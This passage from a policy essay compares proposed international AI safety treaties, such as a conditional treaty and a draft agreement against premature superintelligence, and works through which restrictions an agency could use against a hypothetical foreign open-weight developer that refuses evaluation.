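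The *conditional AI safety treaty*, which Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, would be less strict at first. Countries including the United States and China would agree now to halt dangerous training later, if AI came too close to escaping human control. A more detailed version by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would require audits above a threshold of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

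The condition makes the treaty easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is remote expects never to have to stop. But once an institute decides that the condition has been met, the country with the leading developer would lose most from a pause and might suspect that its rivals had influenced the finding. It could then dispute the evidence or leave the treaty. Officials resisted in a similar but quieter way when they held back approved listings.

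The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and track AI chips to verify compliance. A joint technical body would support inspections, but members would judge serious threats themselves. They would deny chips to countries outside the agreement and could take "protective actions" against a dangerous project there, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

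These measures could reach a developer that ignores every list. They could also start a war if a government misjudged a data centre's purpose, so they would require far stronger evidence than a purchasing ban. A major power would accept such terms only if it believed a rival's superhuman AI, or its own, threatened its survival. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. In October 2026 the United States and China were still discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents.

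### A foreign developer that refuses evaluation

Suppose Kestrel, an invented developer abroad, publishes the weights of a powerful model and also offers it through a free app and a paid online service. An American agency asks to evaluate the model and its safety records, and Kestrel refuses.

The refusal matters less than it would for a closed model, because the agency can download the weights and test them itself. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's open models in 2025. But the agency can't see Kestrel's unreleased models, training data or internal test results. The list should therefore record the refusal and the agency's findings separately.

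Suppose also that of every 100 American users, 60 use Kestrel's app or website, 25 use copies hosted by American cloud companies and 15 run the model on their own machines. If the law allows all of them, the agency has these measures to choose from:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public entry | Purchases by customers who check the list | Use by anyone who prefers a cheap model to a tested one |
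| Purchasing ban | Use by agencies, and by contractors in government work | All other private use |
| Removal from app stores and a block on the website | Most use of Kestrel's own service | Copies on clouds and private machines |
| Ban on payments | Paid subscriptions | The free app and the weights |
| Order to American cloud companies | Hosted copies in the United States | Foreign clouds, private machines and renamed versions |
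| Entity List | Legal purchases of American chips for the next model | Everything already released, and rented chips |

If the agency blocks Kestrel's own service and a third of its users switch to American clouds, 45 people use the model on those clouds and 15 run it on their own machines. If the agency then orders the clouds to stop offering the model and a fifth of the 45 cloud users install it on their own machines, 24 of the original 100 people still use it.

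The measures have removed nearly all of the risk that Kestrel's servers collect Americans' data, because a private copy doesn't have to send anything abroad. But the 76 percent fall in users is weak evidence that the model is less likely to help someone build biological weapons, because people planning an attack are among those most likely to take the trouble to install a private copy.

The agency has more influence over Kestrel's next model, which is still on the company's own computers. It could offer to lift the restrictions on chips and sales if Kestrel allows an evaluation before publishing the weights. A developer that hopes to sell abroad may accept. If Kestrel has enough chips and customers at home, only its own government can make it wait. That government may have its own reasons to do so, as China did in October 2026 when it proposed to restrict exports of certain advanced AI models.
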